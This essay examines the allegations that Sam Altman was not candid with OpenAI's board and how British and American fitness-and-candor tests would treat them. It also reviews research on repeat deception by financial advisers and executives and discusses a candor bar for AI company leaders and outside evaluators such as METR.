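On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. This applied to both his claim that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and his claim that they had unjustly enriched themselves, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The jury also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped, or on OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should count against him.

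The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the case, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The verdict did not decide whether Altman had been candid, because the jury could find that Musk had missed the deadline to sue whether or not it believed Toner and Murati. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled the question, since Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity. Whether Altman had misled the 2023 board was relevant mainly to whether the jury should believe him about other things.

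Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Fortune reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact.

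## How the OpenAI allegations fare under the regulators' tests

Neither the FCA nor the FCC has any say over who runs OpenAI, but their tests can break a general charge of dishonesty into parts that someone could prove or disprove. Toner made such a charge in 2024 when she said Altman had made the board's job very difficult for years by "withholding information", "misrepresenting things" and "in some cases outright lying", according to Fortune. A regulator would want to know which of these he allegedly did in each episode, because each takes different evidence to prove.

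### Five questions for each allegation

A regulator would first ask whether Altman said something false or kept quiet, because silence is wrong only if he had a duty to speak. It would then ask whether the matter affected the board's work, and what Altman knew and intended. The FCC requires intent to deceive, while the FCA can act on recklessness and sometimes on carelessness. It also matters whom he misled, because the board accused him only of lacking candor toward its own members.

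According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a second-hand account of the dismissal, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the other allegation. According to the business newsletter Tech Brew, he suggested at trial that Altman had misled the US Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman acknowledged his indirect stake through Y Combinator, and his lawyers later filed a brief objecting to Molo's attacks.

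The table sets out each allegation as the accusers made it. None of them is a finding.

| Allegation | False statement or silence | Duty to speak | Effect on the board's work | Evidence on state of mind | Who was allegedly misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | Silence | Disputed | Some, though the launch looked minor at the time | He knew about the launch; little suggests he meant to hide it | The board |
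| GPT-4 approvals | False statement | Not needed | Large, because the directors oversaw safety | Nothing public on whether he knew the true number | The board |
| GPT-4 test in India | Silence | Strong, if he knew about the test | Large, for the same reason | Nothing public on what he knew, or when | The board |
| Startup Fund | Silence, alongside an alleged claim to have no financial interest | Strong, because it concerned his own position | Moderate; it bore on his independence | He knew he held the fund and gives a tax reason for it | The board |
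| Legal advice on a safety review | False statement | Not needed | Indirect | Murati did not believe him; his understanding of the advice is unknown | A colleague |
| Toner's board seat | False statements | Not needed | Large; it concerned who oversaw him | He apologized for handling the dispute badly, but did not admit lying | Other directors |
| Conflicting messages to executives | False or inconsistent statements | Not needed | Indirect | Sutskever inferred lying; Altman rejects the description | Colleagues |
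| Senate testimony | Allegedly false statement | Not needed | None shown | Depends on what he took "equity" to include | Senators |

The allegation about the GPT-4 approvals would be the most serious of these if it is true. Altman would have told directors something specific and false about safety, and the committee's records could show whether he did. But the public evidence is thin, and he may have misread a summary or repeated a colleague's mistake. Toner testified that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Lopatto reported, and a slapdash process makes honest confusion about approvals more likely. Under British rules, an honest mistake would be at most a lapse in skill and care. If Altman knew that the committee had approved only one enhancement, he would have failed the integrity test as well.

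### The ChatGPT launch

A station owner with an application before the FCC has to report significant changes within thirty days. Nobody has produced a comparable rule at OpenAI that required Altman to tell the directors about a launch. Without one, the duty has to come from the general principle that an agent must tell a principal what the principal would want to know.

Toner and Zilis both testified that directors wanted to know about the launch of ChatGPT. Taylor and Summers, however, described it as only a research project, according to the technology site The Decoder. Altman's silence should be judged by how the launch looked to a reasonable chief executive in November 2022, not by how famous ChatGPT later became.

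The board papers from that autumn might show whether Altman routinely told the directors about smaller releases. If he did, his silence about this one needs explaining. If he told them about none, they may have tolerated being poorly informed for years without setting a rule. Toner's remark that she was used to an uninformed board fits the second possibility better, though it also reflects poorly on Altman. Mikva rejected part of the FCC's case against RKO because the agency had applied a standard it had not clearly announced when the conduct took place, and Altman could make a similar objection here.

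Altman probably should have told the directors about the launch. A nonprofit board responsible for the safe development of AI would want to know about a public release, even of a research project, and telling them would have taken a minute. Proving deceit is much harder. He could not have expected to hide a product from the board by releasing it publicly, since the directors would have found out within days. Toner concluded that he was not motivated to help the board oversee the company, which describes indifference to the directors rather than a plan to deceive them.

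On this episode alone, the FCC would probably caution him, as it did over KSKQ's incomplete ownership report. The FCA might find a failure of openness if the party left uninformed had been a regulator. Neither agency would have much reason to call him dishonest.

### The Startup Fund

Altman's control of the Startup Fund gives his accusers a more promising case because it involves an alleged statement as well as silence. If he told directors that he had no financial interest in OpenAI without disclosing that he controlled its investment fund, the omission could have made the statement misleading, which the FCC's rule covers. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* puts the fund at $175 million.

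In his defense, he said he earned nothing from the fund and held it only because giving the role to any executive with OpenAI equity would have had "adverse tax consequences", Lopatto reported. He also said he recuses himself from deals between OpenAI and companies in which he has an interest.

If this is true, it removes most of the motive for concealment, but it does not explain why the directors had to find out for themselves. Directors deciding how far to rely on a colleague's independence would want to know that he controlled a fund that carried the company's name, even if he earned nothing from it. Delaware's Supreme Court took a similar view of Haley's pay proposal, which was not binding but could still have mattered to his board.

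If OpenAI's lawyers set up the fund and any director could have read the documents, deliberate concealment is less likely. That still would not amount to telling the board, just as Haley did not inform his directors by involving the head of benefits. The exact words Altman used about his finances matter most. "I have no equity in OpenAI" is a narrower claim than "I have no financial interest in anything connected with OpenAI", and control of a fund that paid him nothing might be consistent with the narrower one.

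The Senate allegation raises the same difficulty. An indirect stake through an incubator may or may not count as equity in ordinary speech. Staley also relied on a narrow reading of a word, saying that "contact" meant meetings in person, and the tribunal rejected his defense after considering what he knew and how the FCA would understand the letter. However, a Senate committee gathers facts to write laws and does not oversee OpenAI's chief executive, and the FCC exempts most of its own rule-writing proceedings from its candor rule. The FCA's guidance treats dishonesty anywhere as relevant, so a proven lie to senators would still count under it.

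### A false statement to a colleague

Murati's allegation about the safety review has the opposite weakness. She described a specific statement and said it was untrue, but Altman made it to her, not to the board. The allegation would fail the FCC's test, because the agency's rule covers statements made to the agency.

British rules are wider. The FCA's examples of a breach of integrity include misleading one's own firm, and a chief technology officer who decides whether a model needs a safety review is acting for the firm. A lie that gets a model past the review would also indirectly affect the directors, who do not test models themselves and rely on the review to catch dangerous ones. A false statement to a colleague about an internal check could therefore damage oversight more than failing to mention a product launch to the board.

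The evidence is stronger than Sutskever's memo suggests. Murati testified that after speaking with Altman she checked with Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose advice was at issue, which Sutskever never did. But even if Kwon's advice differed from Altman's account of it, Altman might have misunderstood it. Lawyers often give qualified answers, and a busy executive may remember only the part that lets the work go ahead. Murati also said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", which is a reason to be cautious about judging his fitness by it.

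### What Altman's denial covers

Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He said he felt badly about the misunderstandings, "but that was never my intent", according to California Insider.

If a judge believed Altman's denial that he intended to deceive anyone, it would defeat a charge of misrepresentation or lack of candor at the FCC. The agency has sometimes treated "wanton, gross, and callous" disregard for the truth as equivalent to intent, as Mikva noted, but ordinary misunderstandings fall well short of that. The denial would be a weaker defense in Britain, where a person with no wish to deceive could still fail the test by seeing a risk that directors would be misled and unreasonably taking it. Nobody appears to have asked Altman in public whether he saw such a risk.

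The allegations are also hard to prove because none combines a clear falsehood with clear evidence that Altman knew the truth. He certainly knew that OpenAI was launching ChatGPT and that he held the Startup Fund, but his accusers mainly complain that he stayed silent about them, and he has an innocent explanation. The accounts of the GPT-4 approvals and the legal advice involve plainer falsehoods, but no public document shows that he knew the truth. In *Staley*, the FCA had both a false letter and hundreds of emails proving that its subject knew it was false.

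### How the FCA would treat the dismissal

The FCA lists dismissal among the matters it considers, with no exception for people who are later reinstated. If Altman applied to run a British bank, he could therefore expect questions about his dismissal in November 2023. How much weight it deserved would depend partly on who reinstated him, why, and what they knew.

OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman before WilmerHale had begun its work, when most of the staff were threatening to leave. That decision shows how much the company needed him, but it is weak evidence about his candor. The board's endorsement in March 2024 deserves more weight because it followed a review. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman, was on the board then, and Taylor said the board had unanimously concluded that Altman was the right leader. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about Altman's candor, or he may have thought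 that Altman should lead OpenAI despite doubts about it.

A British bank that wanted to appoint Altman would have to satisfy itself that he was fit before applying for approval, as the FCA's *FIT 1 General* explains. It should also contact his previous employers. OpenAI would answer through a board that has publicly backed him. Three of the four directors who dismissed him have left, so a regulator that wanted their account would have to contact them itself.

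Britain's rules would also have changed what happened on the day of the dismissal. A company that concludes there are grounds for the regulator to withdraw an executive's approval has to notify the FCA. If OpenAI had been a British bank and its directors had thought Altman's conduct serious enough, they would have had to share their reasons with the FCA. The FCA also expects firms to assess people fairly and, where appropriate, to ask them for an explanation, even when an allegation concerns their private life, but OpenAI's directors did not ask Altman for one.

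The FCA would then look at what has happened since. Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Murati testified that problems persisted after his return, and that he avoided controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. Both accounts could be accurate, because Taylor and Summers were describing how he treated directors and Murati was describing how he managed executives. OpenAI's new whistleblower hotline and stricter conflict policy make concealment harder, but these are changes by the company, and the FCA's guidance gives more weight to whether the individual has changed.

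### Permission to dismiss and fitness to lead

WilmerHale found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it to. Both his critics and his defenders can cite part of this finding, but it does not establish whether he would pass a fit and proper test.

A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer believes. Toner said on the 2024 podcast that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", and called this a completely unworkable position for a board. She was right, even if all their suspicions were mistaken, because directors who have to check everything the chief executive tells them cannot oversee a company in a few hours a month. But their loss of trust concerns one board's relationship with a chief executive, and another board might trust the same person for good reason.

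The finding that Altman's conduct did not require removal is not decisive in his favor either. Staley kept his job at Barclays for two years after the letter that later got him banned from senior roles in finance. Boards consider how much a departure would harm the company, and OpenAI's directors had just learned that nearly all their employees might leave if Altman did. A regulator judging someone's fitness should give that harm little weight, since otherwise valuable executives could mislead people in ways that less valuable ones could not.

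WilmerHale could have helped by explaining what the directors had been told and when. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust. According to The Decoder, Toner has criticized the company for not publishing the full results. Zilis testified to a similar concern, that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Without those details, a regulator could not adopt WilmerHale's conclusion and would have to investigate for itself.

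### A pattern of small lapses

The directors relied on a pattern of conduct rather than any single act to justify removing Altman, and the FCA's guidance gives some support to that approach. Under the guidance, it is relevant whether a breach was repeated or part of a pattern, and repeated breaches can raise doubts about a person even when a single one would not have mattered.

American judges have been more suspicious of overall impressions. In a 1980 case about two radio stations in Greenwood, Mississippi, a federal appeals court told the FCC to explain how each violation contributed to its penalty. "Rarely should the agency be permitted to take a 'gestalt' approach," the court warned, meaning one based on a reaction to the whole situation. Mikva quoted the warning in *RKO* and then examined the FCC's grounds separately. He accepted only the lack of candor as a reason to refuse the license.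 He could not have separated the good reason from the bad ones if the FCC had relied on a general impression of RKO.

A regulator can still consider a pattern under this warning. Bazelon (1980), who wrote the decision in the Greenwood case, upheld the FCC's refusal to renew both licenses. The court wanted the agency to establish each violation and its weight before combining them. The FCC's El Paso order follows this sequence. The FCC first asks whether the cousin controlled the stations, took part in an unauthorized transfer and deceived the agency, and only then whether she is qualified "given these apparent violations".

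There is a reasonable argument against taking the episodes one at a time. Suppose there are six, and each has a 60 percent chance of an innocent explanation. A tribunal would reject all six individually. But if they are independent of one another, the chance that all six are innocent is

0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent. Someone who dismissed each allegation in turn would then be overlooking strong evidence that at least one of them was true.

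The OpenAI episodes are not independent, though. Much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so one mistake by her could affect several episodes. The directors compared notes, and people who have stopped believing someone tend to interpret the next ambiguous event as another deception. Sutskever also spent months gathering evidence of what he saw as deception. Nobody appears to have collected occasions when Altman promptly told the board the truth, so it is hard to know how unusual six bad episodes would be.

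Even a sound calculation would not identify which episode was dishonest. A regulator needs to know this because a lie to directors about safety approvals would deserve a much heavier response than an evasive answer to a colleague about who ran a research team. A regulator that can prove one serious lie also doesn't need a pattern. Mikva quoted an FCC decision that said nobody gets "one bite" at the apple of deceit.

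The pattern argument is therefore most useful after someone has proved at least one deception. If a tribunal found that Altman had knowingly misstated the GPT-4 approvals, his silence about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund would look worse, and could reasonably count toward unfitness. If it found no deception in any episode, the silences would still suggest that he kept his board poorly informed. Six such lapses might justify dismissing him without showing that he lied.

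### What a tribunal would still need

A tribunal would need documents more than further opinions of Altman's character. The joint safety committee's records should show how many GPT-4 enhancements it approved, and the board's minutes might show how many Altman reported. Messages from late 2022 could reveal when he learned of the test in India. The useful papers on the Startup Fund are its founding documents and whatever Altman signed about his financial interests. Kwon's messages might show what legal advice he gave on the safety review and how clearly he gave it.

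Lawyers at the trial did not question Altman about these matters in enough detail. Molo asked whether he always told the truth, and Altman said that he typically did but had told the occasional lie, the Daily Journal reported. Asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so," according to the German broadcaster DW. Most honest people would have to give similar answers. Molo also spent more than ten minutes listing people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge wanted him to move on. It would have been more useful to ask Altman about one statement at a time, with the relevant document in front of him.

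Altman would also need to know exactly what he was accused of. He testified that when the directors dismissed him, they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and that they would not go into why. At trial he said he was not aware of some specific accusations (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Nobody can rebut an unspecified charge, though the directors' refusal to explain is not evidence that they were wrong. Mikva would not let the FCC reject RKO's denials about its financial reports without hearing witnesses, and most of the OpenAI allegations also depend on what Altman knew.

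A regulator with authority over OpenAI would have had good reason to investigate in November 2023. Two former directors have since testified that Altman's silence about ChatGPT troubled them, and Toner has accused him of giving the board false information about safety. The public record would not support a ban for lack of integrity in Britain or a finding of misrepresentation at the FCC, because nobody has shown that he knowingly misled the board or knowingly risked doing so. The record does not clear him either. The safety committee's records and Kwon's evidence could still settle two of the most serious allegations for or against him.

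## Whether past deception predicts future deception

The legal purpose of Staley's ban was to protect the public, and the FCC asks whether a dishonest applicant is likely to be forthright in future. Both assume that someone who has misled one overseer is more likely than other people to mislead the next. If that is wrong, a ban punishes the person without protecting anyone.

No published study appears to have followed executives after a board or regulator found that they had misled it. There are few such executives, and researchers can't see whether those who are banned would do it again. The best evidence comes from the lower ranks of the financial industry, where researchers can study more than a million people.

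### Financial advisers who offend again

FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, publishes advisers' disciplinary histories online. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses them to track about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counts only six of FINRA's twenty-three disclosure categories as misconduct, including final regulatory and criminal cases and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award. It excludes complaints that were pending, withdrawn or decided against the customer.

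In an average year, 0.6 percent of advisers had a new misconduct disclosure. Of those who did, 11 percent had another the next year. The figure fell to about 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth, still more than double the average. When Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, those with a record were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

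Bad luck cannot explain this. About 27 percent of the registered advisers with a record had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues could observe advisers for an average of 3.6 years after a first disclosure, so if misconduct struck at random, the share of repeat offenders would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 percent.

The decline over nine years somewhat supports the *RKO* court's doubts about predicting from old conduct, and the FCA's practice of considering how long ago a breach happened. One episode can produce disclosures in successive years, which may explain part of the early peak but would not explain a raised risk nine years later.

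Even at five times the usual risk, an adviser with a record had roughly a 3 percent chance of a new disclosure in a typical year. A customer can still reasonably avoid such an adviser, since choosing another is easy, but a regulator needs a better reason to end someone's career.

The true rate of reoffending could be higher or lower than the recorded one. Much misconduct never comes to light, but customers and employers may also watch an adviser more closely after a first offense. About a quarter of offenders left the industry within a year, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if they had stayed. Many of those who lost their jobs moved to firms that employed more offenders, and those firms' tolerance of misconduct may have contributed to any later offenses.

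Most of the misconduct also harmed customers rather than misleading an overseer, and some of it involved no deceit. About a third of disputes involved misrepresentation or omitted key facts, while a quarter involved unsuitable investments. But the results were similar when Egan and colleagues counted only clear cases of dishonesty, such as fraud.

*Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) comes closer to testing what happens under a new overseer. Many American brokers are also licensed to sell insurance, which state regulators supervise. Brokers who had committed misconduct under FINRA continued to have higher rates of misconduct in insurance. When FINRA proposed rules in 2018 and 2019 to push out brokers with bad records, thousands of high-risk brokers left its system, but 98 percent of them were still registered to sell insurance when the researchers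 checked.

The former brokers working in insurance had a new regulator, but their work was not entirely new. More than 90 percent of them could sell annuities, a retirement product, so many of the old temptations probably remained. If a bank's chief executive moved to an AI company, much more than the regulator would change.

### Studies of chief executives

Advisers deal with many customers, often alone, and have frequent chances to mislead them. A chief executive makes fewer statements to a regulator, usually after lawyers have checked them, and each statement may have far greater consequences. The rate at which advisers reoffend therefore cannot be applied directly to chief executives.

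*Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2012) compared the chief executives of 109 American companies that had faced SEC enforcement over accounting fraud with those of matched companies. Each match was in the same broad industry and had a similar estimated risk of fraud. Private investigators searched official databases for the executives' legal records. Twenty percent of the chief executives at the fraud companies had a record from before the fraud, compared with 4.5 percent at the others. Their offenses included speeding, drunk driving, drug crimes and domestic violence.

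None of these offenses is a form of deceit, but they may reflect a disregard for rules. They do not seem to reflect general carelessness, since records were about as common among chief executives whose companies had made honest accounting errors (8 percent) as among those whose companies had not (7 percent). Davidson and colleagues also compared the chief executive with the finance chief within each of 75 fraud companies, which rules out differences between companies as an explanation. The SEC was 42 percent more likely to name an executive as a perpetrator if that executive had a record.

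The sample was small and included only frauds the SEC caught. Half the companies were fraud cases by design, so the study cannot show how many executives with a speeding ticket go on to falsify accounts. A board that screened out everyone with a record would still have missed 80 percent of the chief executives at the fraud companies.

Infidelity is more like a lack of candor, because it usually means deceiving someone who relies on you. In 2015 hackers published customer data from Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) matched names and billing addresses in the data to people in four groups.

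Among 960 Chicago police officers with a record of complaints, 2.9 percent had paid to use the site, compared with 1.3 percent of similar officers with few or no complaints. Among 1,319 financial advisers with recent misconduct, 3.3 percent had paid, compared with 1.4 percent of matched advisers. Among 613 people whom the SEC had sued for fraud and similar offenses, 4.1 percent had paid, compared with 2.3 percent of comparable advisers, though that gap was statistically weaker.

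The fourth group was the leaders of public companies between 2008 and 2014. A company whose chief executive or finance chief had paid for the site was 5.6 percentage points more likely to face a shareholder class action or restate its accounts in a given year. The average risk was 5.6 percent, so the risk for these companies was roughly double. But the result is based on only 47 chief executives and 48 finance chiefs. A class action is also only an accusation, and companies sometimes restate their accounts to correct honest mistakes.

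Griffin and colleagues see their results as evidence that honesty carries over between private and professional life. The results probably show some connection, but it would be of little use to a regulator. Nearly 97 percent of the advisers with misconduct had not paid for the site, and Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that past misconduct is a better predictor.

Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, unethical culture, and corporate misbehavior*, studied chief executives who had probably deceived investors about their own pay by backdating stock options. A stock option lets its holder buy shares at a set price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Backdating means pretending that the company granted the option on an earlier day, when the shares were cheaper. The researchers flagged 249 chief executives because at least 30 percent of their option grants or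 exercises looked backdated, and added 12 named in enforcement actions or settlements. The companies these executives led were more likely to commit fraud to overstate earnings.

Of these studies, this study comes closest to examining executives who mislead an overseer. It shows that different kinds of deception tend to occur at the same company, especially when the chief executive came from outside. It does not establish that the executive would deceive the next company's board. Most of the 261 were only suspects, and no tribunal had found that they did anything wrong.

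### How much honesty depends on the situation

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in settings that included classwork, homework and games. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The correlation between different kinds of test was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depended largely on the situation.

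The psychologist Roger Burton reanalyzed their data in 1963 and found a modest general tendency toward honesty or dishonesty beneath the variation. Weak links between single acts can also hide a stronger link between long records. If any two tests have a correlation of 0.2, a standard statistical formula puts the correlation between the average of ten tests and the average of ten others at

(10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.71.

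One lie therefore reveals little about someone's general honesty, but a long record can reveal a lot. This is a problem for Staley's ban, which rested on one letter in a career of more than forty years, and a reason to look for a pattern of proven deceptions.

Recent experiments also find both consistency and variation in people's honesty. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, describe a task in which people privately roll a die and earn more for reporting a higher number. Most lie less than they could, but they lie more if they can roll several times, apparently because rolling a high number that did not count makes the lie feel justified. In *How often do you cheat?*, some participants were honest in every task and others dishonest in every one, but a personality questionnaire did not distinguish honest participants from dishonest ones. Three-quarters of the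 participants in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* cheated, and their honesty scores were also much the same as those of participants who did not. Other studies do link low scores to more dishonesty, according to *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating*. Still, a regulator would do better to look at what executives have done than to give them a personality test.

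Shalvi and colleagues caution that most of this research covers people who act alone and face no punishment. A chief executive writing to a regulator usually has help from colleagues and risks their career if the letter is false.

If honesty depends on the situation, the case for judging leaders on their private lives is weaker, and it may make more sense to look at how they have treated boards and regulators before, which would then be the best guide to whether they will mislead a board. Egan and colleagues found some evidence of such consistency among financial advisers, whose repeat offenses tended to resemble their earlier ones.

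Later behavior can also depend on whether earlier misconduct had consequences. Brokers can ask arbitrators to delete customers' and employers' allegations from their public records. Honigsberg and Jacob's *Deleting misconduct* (2021) examined 6,660 such requests made between 2007 and 2016. FINRA randomly generates the lists of possible arbitrators, and some lists have more lenient arbitrators than others, so the study could estimate the effect of deletion itself on later behavior. Brokers who won a deletion because they drew a lenient list later faced new allegations in more years than similar brokers who lost.

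Much of the increase came from allegations that arbitrators also later deleted, and some of these may have been unfounded. Brokers with clean records also stayed in the industry longer, which gave them more time to offend. But if keeping a record does make brokers behave better, a public finding against a chief executive might prevent some later deception even without a ban.

### Accusations and proven findings

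The more often honest people are accused of deception, the less an accusation reveals about someone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 leaders, 100 habitually deceive their overseers. Sixty percent of these deceivers are accused of deception, as are 10 percent of the other leaders. Deception is proven against the same 60 percent of deceivers, but against only 1 percent of the other leaders.

| | Habitual deceivers reached | Others reached | Chance that a person reached is a habitual deceiver |
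|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 60/150 = 40% |
| Proven finding | 60 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 60/69 ≈ 87% |

In this hypothetical example, an accusation raises the probability that someone is a deceiver from 10 to 40 percent, which is a good reason to investigate. But barring everyone accused would exclude 90 people who are not deceivers in order to stop 60 who are. Requiring proof would reduce the number of non-deceivers excluded from 90 to 9. These figures cannot be applied to Altman or any other real person.

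The example probably overstates how many deceivers a tribunal would catch, since it would miss some whom accusers had correctly identified. If a tribunal made findings against only 30 of the 100 habitual deceivers, a person with a finding against them would still have a 77 percent chance (30/39) of being one, but the other 70 would remain in their posts. That chance also depends on how common deceivers are. If they made up only 2 percent of leaders and the tribunal made findings against 60 percent of them, a person with a finding against them would have just a 55 percent chance of being a habitual deceiver.

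Even allegations that arbitrators had agreed to erase helped to predict brokers' behavior. Honigsberg and Jacob found that arbitrators granted 84 percent of the deletion requests that they decided on the merits, yet brokers who had won a deletion were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If the average risk is 0.6 percent a year, as Egan and colleagues found, the risk for these brokers is still only about 2 percent a year. That might justify inspecting them more often, but not banning them on the basis of accusations alone.

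A candor bar should therefore require a proven finding, and the quality of the evidence matters as much as the formal standard of proof. A tribunal that only has to decide what is more likely than not could be wrong almost half the time in its closest cases.

Better proof cannot remove every error of prediction. The 1 percent in the example includes both people whom a tribunal wrongly found to have lied and people who lied once and would not do it again. To tell the second group from habitual deceivers, a regulator has to weigh the rest of each person's record, as the FCA does.

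## The case for a candor bar for AI leaders, and the objections

The argument for a candor bar has five premises:

1. Overseers of an AI company depend on its leaders for facts they cannot get elsewhere.
2. A leader who misleads them weakens their oversight of every subject, not just the one the leader misled them about.
3. A person who has deceived an overseer is more likely than other people to do it again.
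4. No other check can replace the leader's word.
5. AI could do enough harm to justify excluding someone from the job.

Different people hold different parts of this argument, and someone can hold one part without wanting a candor bar. Sharpe holds something close to the first premise, but about boards in general. Toner relied on the second when she said that directors could not do their work if they could not believe Altman. The FCC's character policy is based on the third. Critics of the AI companies' outside evaluators defend the fourth, and the Upper Tribunal accepted a version of the fifth for the head of a bank.

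### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can test a released AI model, but companies also use unreleased models, which can be the best evidence of how fast the technology is moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

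The faster pace would have been harder to see from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter commentary, that adding recent unreleased models raised one estimate of the pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Without those models, the data would still have been consistent with a single jump. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, a date that outsiders who watch only public launches would miss, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

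Overseers can sometimes learn such things from people other than the leader. OpenAI's directors got much of their information about Altman from Murati and Sutskever. But overseers cannot count on getting the facts in time. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before he wrote his memo, and most employees have more to lose by speaking up than a chief scientist does.

### How far one deception spreads

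A chief executive's lie to the board about one subject can weaken oversight of the rest, because directors who catch it do not know which of the other reports to check.

But people often lie selectively. Staley misled the FCA about a friendship, and the Upper Tribunal saw no evidence that he had lacked integrity at any other time. A chief executive who hides an affair may be scrupulous about safety tests. A deception makes everything a person says less reliable, but not equally, so a false safety report is a much stronger reason to exclude an AI leader than a false answer about an affair.

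It is uncertain whether a leader who misled a board or regulator would do it again. Research on American brokers points to a higher risk, but it supports excluding someone only when the misconduct has been proven and is weighed with the rest of their record.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A leader's honesty would matter less if outsiders could see what was happening inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. By October 15 a team from METR had started work, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wants the evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

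Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms of this access. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

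In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization's assessment has an agreed scope. The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are better than some earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review, though it made no redactions.

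| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risks at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any of it; did neither |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Could redact anything non-public; redacted most of the best evidence |
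| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | No veto; redactions only in preset categories |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison works for access but not for authority, because a bank cannot remove its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could take back any power METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would probably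 have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right about authority and has a point about numbers. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study of research speed and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. But METR then published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Gyges's view that METR cannot be a meaningful check.

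METR still relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. Brinsa reports that METR's staff worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. If Anthropic's leaders had given false figures, METR might not have noticed.

Readers saw even less evidence than METR did, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR could show where a redaction mattered but not what it removed, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

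A redaction hides evidence from the public without misleading an overseer who can read the original. METR read the originals but has no power to act on them. Congress has that power, and Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena doesn't rely on anyone's goodwill, but Congress has to know which documents to ask for. METR's list of redacted evidence would help Congress identify them, much as JPMorgan's tip helped the FCA obtain Staley's emails.

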